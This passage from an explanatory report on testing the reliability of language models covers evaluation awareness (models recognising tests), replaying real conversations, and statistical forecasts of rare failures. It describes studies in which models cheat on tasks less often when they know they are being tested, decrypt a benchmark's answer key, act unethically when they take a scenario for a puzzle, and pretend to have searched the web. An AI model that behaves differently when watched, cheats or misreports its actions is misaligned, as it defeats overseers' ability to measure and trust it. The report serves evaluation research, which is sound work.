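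Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used these methods in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* to study test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. They compared the models' activations, what the models wrote about being tested, and how they responded to steering. Steering along the probes' directions could change how much a model's output referred to a test. In versions of the open model Olmo from successive stages of training, recognition was present before any training to follow instructions. It grew during the first stage of that training and then stayed stable, while the effects of steering kept growing at every stage.

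Behaviour alone could not reveal this much, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. But Heidari and colleagues stress that activations, statements and responses to steering do not match. A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies tests, such as tidy formatting, which weakens it as an explanation of a specific failure. Steering can change that feature too, and perhaps others that the researchers did not intend to change.

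Anthropic applies interpretability to individual test transcripts, which is closer to taking apart one broken unit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated behaviour audit, and a judge then scores the evidence for test recognition from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects recognition to a concrete choice the model made. The score is still an interpretation of the evidence, so to establish that recognition caused the choice, someone would have to remove the recognition, rerun the test and see whether the model chose differently.

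### Behaviour that the test adds

The audit found such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If the judge is right, a large minority of these tests measured how the model behaves when it recognises a test. However, cheema complains that Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with a model, barely estimates whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

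A model that recognises a test sometimes behaves in ways that it could not in normal use. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, which improved the score. A customer's research question has no encrypted answer key, so this behaviour is an artefact of the test, like the heat build-up at the highest voltage in the test of magnet insulation.

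More often, recognizing a test changes the rate of a familiar failure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous writer peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

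These results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold more widely, a tester who knew that the model recognised every test would have to multiply the measured cheating rate by about five for Fable 5.2, but by only 1.08 for Fable 5.1, to estimate the rate in normal use. Nobody could have predicted the newer model's multiplier from the older one's, even though both models come from the same developer.

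Telling a model that it is being tested also differs from letting it work this out. Other researchers have intervened in the recognition itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. It also notes that models that mention being tested often behave more safely. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes steering several open models towards and away from test recognition, which changed their performance on safety tasks. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, an account of the same line of work, reports that the effect differed between models.

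Recognising a test can make a model behave worse. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini recognised that scenarios were artificial. The model acted unethically more often when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a hacking competition. In such a case, the test exaggerates how often the model would act unethically in real use.

A model may also recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. The share of transcripts that mention a test is therefore a poor measure of how much recognising the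 test changes a model's behaviour.

One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and says readers should consider that absence together with the findings on test recognition.

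### Whether harsher tests are easier to recognise

Artificial stress could plausibly make a model more likely to recognize that it is being tested. An agent that handles invoices will rarely encounter a threatening manager, an unprotected password and a deadline all at once. A tester who combines them to save time creates a situation that is much more common in tests than in real work. Planted errors may have the same effect if they are stranger or more frequent than the model's own.

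If so, stress would have two effects that could work against each other. Suppose each step of stress doubles a model's true failure rate, and recognising a test cuts the rate to a fifth, roughly as in peralice's result for Fable 5.2.

| Stress level | Tests the model recognises | Failure rate without recognition | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal use) | 0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 1.8% |
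| 2 | 30% | 4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 60% | 8% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 90% | 16% | 4.5% |

A tester who measured levels 2 to 4 and extended the trend back to normal use would predict a failure rate of about 2.1%, twice the true value. The tester would also underestimate the failure rate in a severe situation in service, expecting 4.5% when the model would fail 16% of the time. If recognition made failures more common, as in the Gemini case, the measured rates would rise too steeply and the prediction for normal use would be too low.

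Weak evidence suggests that stress makes a language model more likely to recognize that it is being evaluated. *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?* describes a small independent experiment with Claude Opus 4.7. The model mentioned being evaluated in 7 of 150 replies to prompts with a threatening framing, and in none of 150 replies under each of two milder conditions. If the replies were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance in only about one or two of every hundred experiments. But the mentions were concentrated in a few tasks, so the evidence is weaker than that. Some of the prompts also referred to evaluation, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the threat alone. Other measures, such as how often the model hedged, stayed about the same.

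*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of published findings on an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, notes that clear cases of recognition appeared mainly in settings such as the most extreme scenarios. This fits the idea, but extreme scenarios may differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides stress. Neither source reports a better experiment, which would raise one stress in steps, keep everything else the same, and record both recognition and failures at each step.

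Researchers could also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested during a stress test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they steered the model by adjusting its activations, it behaved in the test as it did with real users. They could check this because they had built the difference into the model and knew how it should behave without it. With an ordinary model, a tester who sees more failures after steering cannot tell whether they are the model's normal behaviour or damage done by the steering.

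### Replaying real work

Many researchers reply that the tests should look more realistic. One way is to reuse real conversations, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took users' conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details and had the new model write its own final reply to each. Software then labelled the replies for safety-relevant behaviour. The prompts came from people who wanted something done, so they contained few of the clues that reveal an invented scenario. The system card for a later model, GPT-5.6, includes forecasts based on simulating OpenAI's internal traffic in a similar way.

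The method removes most of the doubt about whether the conditions are realistic. OpenAI acknowledges that users' requests change over time and that faithful reconstruction is difficult. Reconstruction is probably hardest for agents, because a replayed agent needs working copies of the files, databases and websites the original used, and the agent may recognize from those copies that it is being tested.

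Replaying only the final reply is a weak test for errors that build up, because the old model wrote every earlier reply and the new one continues from a history containing the old one's mistakes. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested also continued from histories they had not written, but those histories were artificial, while the mistakes here at least came naturally from some model. To find out how the new model's own mistakes accumulate, testers would have to let it run the whole task from the beginning.

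Replaying also removes the acceleration, because the stresses are at their normal levels and failures are as rare as they are in service. A tester could raise one stress slightly within a real task, for instance by changing a single figure in an earlier reply, and check whether the model became more likely to recognise the test. Smaller changes are less likely to introduce new behaviour, but they also save less time. Engineers face the same compromise when they lower the oven temperature in an accelerated life test.

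## Predicting rare language-model failures from many ordinary runs

Testers who leave every stress at its normal level can still save time by running many copies of a model at once. A thousand copies running for an hour provide a thousand hours of evidence.

Every copy of a language model has the same weights, so testers examine the model that customers will use rather than a carefully made prototype. They can also restore a saved conversation and continue it a hundred times from the same point, whereas nobody can return a cracked valve to its state before the crack.

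Resetting an agent is harder, because its surroundings have to be restored too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to solve this by having a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using the original run, a matching copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. When a judge model was asked which of two continuations was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the judge chose the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time.

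### Copies share every flaw

A test of 1,000 chips samples the differences between chips, whereas 1,000 runs of one language model sample only the randomness in its word choices and the variety of tasks the tester has chosen.

Suppose a tester picks 20 tasks at random from real use, runs each 500 times and sees no failures. If all 10,000 runs were independent samples of real use, the tester could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. But if the model always fails on some tasks and never on others, the test provides only 20 independent observations, and at the same confidence level the model could fail on up to 14% of real tasks.

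Actual results lie between these extremes. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, runs agents repeatedly on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

Developers' published results do not always make the distinction clear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result from repeated runs of a single task and an Anthropic result that counted tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each. Neither count can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. If a developer reports 0% without the number of runs, there may still have been failures, because the figure may be rounded.

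Shared flaws also weaken safeguards that use one copy of a model to check another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Two agents that each miss 1% of errors would both miss 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but 1 in 100 if they missed the same errors.

### Ten thousand hours without a failure

If N independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure per run is

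p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

*CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to test control programs trained by trial and error, uses the same formula at 90% confidence, where about 45 runs without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5%. If 10,000 one-hour runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 0.0003 per hour, or one failure in 3,300 hours.

That limit is less reassuring for an agent that must work for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break. If the hourly failure rate stays constant, the agent's chance of failing at least once could be as high as 1 − 0.9997^1,000, or 26%.

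The tester could get the same limit from ten runs of 1,000 hours each, again with no failures. The total running time would still be 10,000 hours, and the tester would not have to assume a constant failure rate. The one-hour runs save only calendar time, because they can run in parallel and all finish in an hour instead of six weeks.

The Weibull distribution shows how much the prediction depends on the assumption. The exponent in its formula grows as t^β, where β is the shape parameter. One-hour runs limit this exponent to 0.0003 at one hour, so it could be as high as 0.0003 × 1,000^β at 1,000 hours.

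| Shape parameter β | Upper limit on the chance of failure within 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling failure rate) | 7% |
| 1 (constant rate) | 26% |
| 1.2 (rising rate) | 70% |
| 1.5 (rising rate) | more than 99.9% |

If a failure needs accumulated history, short runs put no upper limit on how often it happens in longer ones. An agent's memory might work well until it holds 200 hours of notes, then start to return outdated ones. Ten million one-hour runs that each start with an empty memory would never produce that failure.

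Testers could save an agent's state after 200 hours and start many short runs from there. But they would first have to run the agent for 200 hours, and even a thousand short runs from that state would sample only one history. To learn how often histories go wrong, they would need many long runs.

Even when the trials are independent and duration doesn't matter, a result without failures provides little evidence about very rare events. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly such a result favours a failure rate of half p over a rate of p. After 520 prompts without a failure, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1 if p is 1%, but by only 1.3 to 1 if p is 0.1%. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure favour the lower rate by less than 2 to 1 if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

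### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's failure rate is constant over a task, with time measured by how long a person would need for the same work. A long task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, so each agent would have a half-life. A constant failure rate corresponds to a shape parameter of 1.

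Later analysts fitted Weibull curves to agents' success on tasks of different lengths and found shape parameters below 1 (between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models). In 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. If so, the 26% in the example would be too pessimistic.

Zhao shows that such curves can't support this conclusion, because they combine easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and agents fail at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour on those and 0.01 per hour on the easy ones. The average rate starts at about 0.26 per hour. After ten hours it is below 0.014 because nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, even though the rate for each run hasn't changed. The same thing happens when a batch of chips contains some defective units that fail early.

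Repeated runs help to separate the two effects. Four runs of a task carry four times the risk of one run. If the failure rate within a task were constant, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time would be a quarter of the length at which a single run does. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which found that the length was only about 2.3 times shorter. In Zhao's model, the accumulated risk therefore quadruples when a task becomes 2.3 times as long, which gives a shape parameter of about 1.6. One-hour runs would then put no useful limit on the probability of failure within 1,000 hours.

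However, this calculation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested a similar assumption with two open models, on a task whose individual steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Something other than a rising failure rate could therefore explain METR's data, but a short run may also be a poor substitute for the beginning of a long one.

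### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

For failures within a single reply, testers can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close each query comes to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the unwanted output in any one answer to a particular query. Hardware testers do something similar when they track a part's drifting resistance instead of waiting for the part to fail.

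Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume a straight-line relation for the highest scores:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends the line to the number of queries expected after release. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many but not all distributions.

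Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. From the first point to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The formula predicts another fall of a third for every further tenfold increase in queries, so one query in 10,000 should reach 4.6%, and one in 100,000 should reach 13%. A developer could therefore predict from 1,000 queries that 100,000 will probably include one with a 13% chance of failure.

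To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They mostly measured the probability that Claude models would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of sample sizes, that share was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

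A factor of ten is a wide margin, and these tests extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. A developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion expected requests would need to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this requires only "slightly more extrapolation" on their logarithmic graph. Evans distrusted large acceleration factors and would presumably have been less confident.

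The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, as they will if users reword refused queries or share a trick that works.

### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tried. In one of the worse cases, chosen as an illustration, they used 250 prompts to predict the results for 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although it extrapolated by a factor of only eight.

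One explanation is that the highest scores don't follow a straight line. Another is that the small sample may lack a rare kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is unusually dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and its ten highest scores will then all come from ordinary queries. A million requests after release will include about 100 of the dangerous ones. Chip makers face the same problem when oven tests don't trigger the mechanism that causes most failures in service.

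Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned small models so that their highest risk scores would follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. A model trained this way could learn to score well on the chosen measure while failing in some other way. To check for this, they used a game in which the model had to protect a password and looked for leaks later in the reply. They found none in the trained models they sampled.

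Another weakness of the original method is that one chosen sentence represents all harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any answer that a judge model considers harmful. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, then correct for the steering by giving each harmful answer x a weight:

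weight = p_original(x) / p_steered(x)

If the steered copy gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. The average weight, counting safe answers as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. This is a form of acceleration, but the tester can calculate the conversion exactly from the two models' probabilities, without a law such as Arrhenius's. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. It requires access to the model's parameters, and it could still miss a harmful answer that the steered copy rarely gives. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

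They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. For one harmful question, the most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised that chance from about one in a million to 19%. Their estimates from 30% of a set of reworded questions still predicted the highest risks in the other 70% well. But this was an easy test, because both groups included rewordings of the same questions and the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first.

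### Forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues used new models to replay old conversations, then compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release. None of the tests above made that comparison. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four OpenAI models released between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in real use.

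Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

Replaying was about as accurate overall for GPT-5.4 as simply assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for only 3 of the 9 types whose rates changed by less than half, but for 8 of the 11 with larger changes, which are the ones a developer most needs to be warned about.

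The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real service. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the service, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

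The comparison would miss any type of failure that the automated grader cannot recognise, because the same grader labelled the replies before and after release. The sample is also too small to reliably include the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

OpenAI has since published forecasts of this kind for GPT-5.5, using conversations with GPT-5.4. The forecasts cover the model without the other safeguards around it, so OpenAI expects lower failure rates in actual use.

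### Failures without a record of use

Outsiders can't easily repeat these comparisons because, as OpenAI acknowledges, laboratories usually cannot share real conversations, which are private. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They are useful for comparing types of failure, but outsiders would still need the observed rates to check them.

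Public records of AI failures do not provide failure rates. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie find that AI incident registries describe what went wrong but not how much the systems were used. They recommend using these records to classify failures rather than to estimate how often they occur. For agents, they want each failure recorded with the number of hours worked or tool calls made, and the versions of the model, tools and memory.

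Data on self-driving cars show why the amount of use matters. In California between December 2017 and November 2019, Zoox reported that its cars left autonomous mode about seven times as often per mile as Waymo reported for its own. Waymo reported more occasions in total, 224 to Zoox's 58, because its cars drove much further.

### Models that change before experience accumulates

Even complete records would lose value quickly. Pan, Hong and Xie warn that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, tools or data change. The four OpenAI releases in Williams and colleagues' study came out within about eight months. By contrast, the same AT&T round-cell batteries were in service for years before their problems began.

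Heavy use can expose rare faults in a language model even if the model is replaced after two months. At a million conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations appears about 600 times in that period. Heavy use doesn't help with failures that take six months of accumulated memory to develop, because no user will have had the model for that long. If the memory passes to the next model, that model will be using notes that the earlier model wrote.

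Experience with earlier models can still support a prediction, as experience with the pump did for its similar successor. The simple forecast for GPT-5.4 succeeded, which suggests that many failure rates change little from one release to the next. But calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so records from the previous model would not have helped predict it.

Developers could also use the error in the last forecast to correct the next one. For calculator hacking, they would multiply the next prediction by 21. But OpenAI has since fixed the main suspected cause of that error, a difference in how the replay system generated replies, so the correction is out of date.
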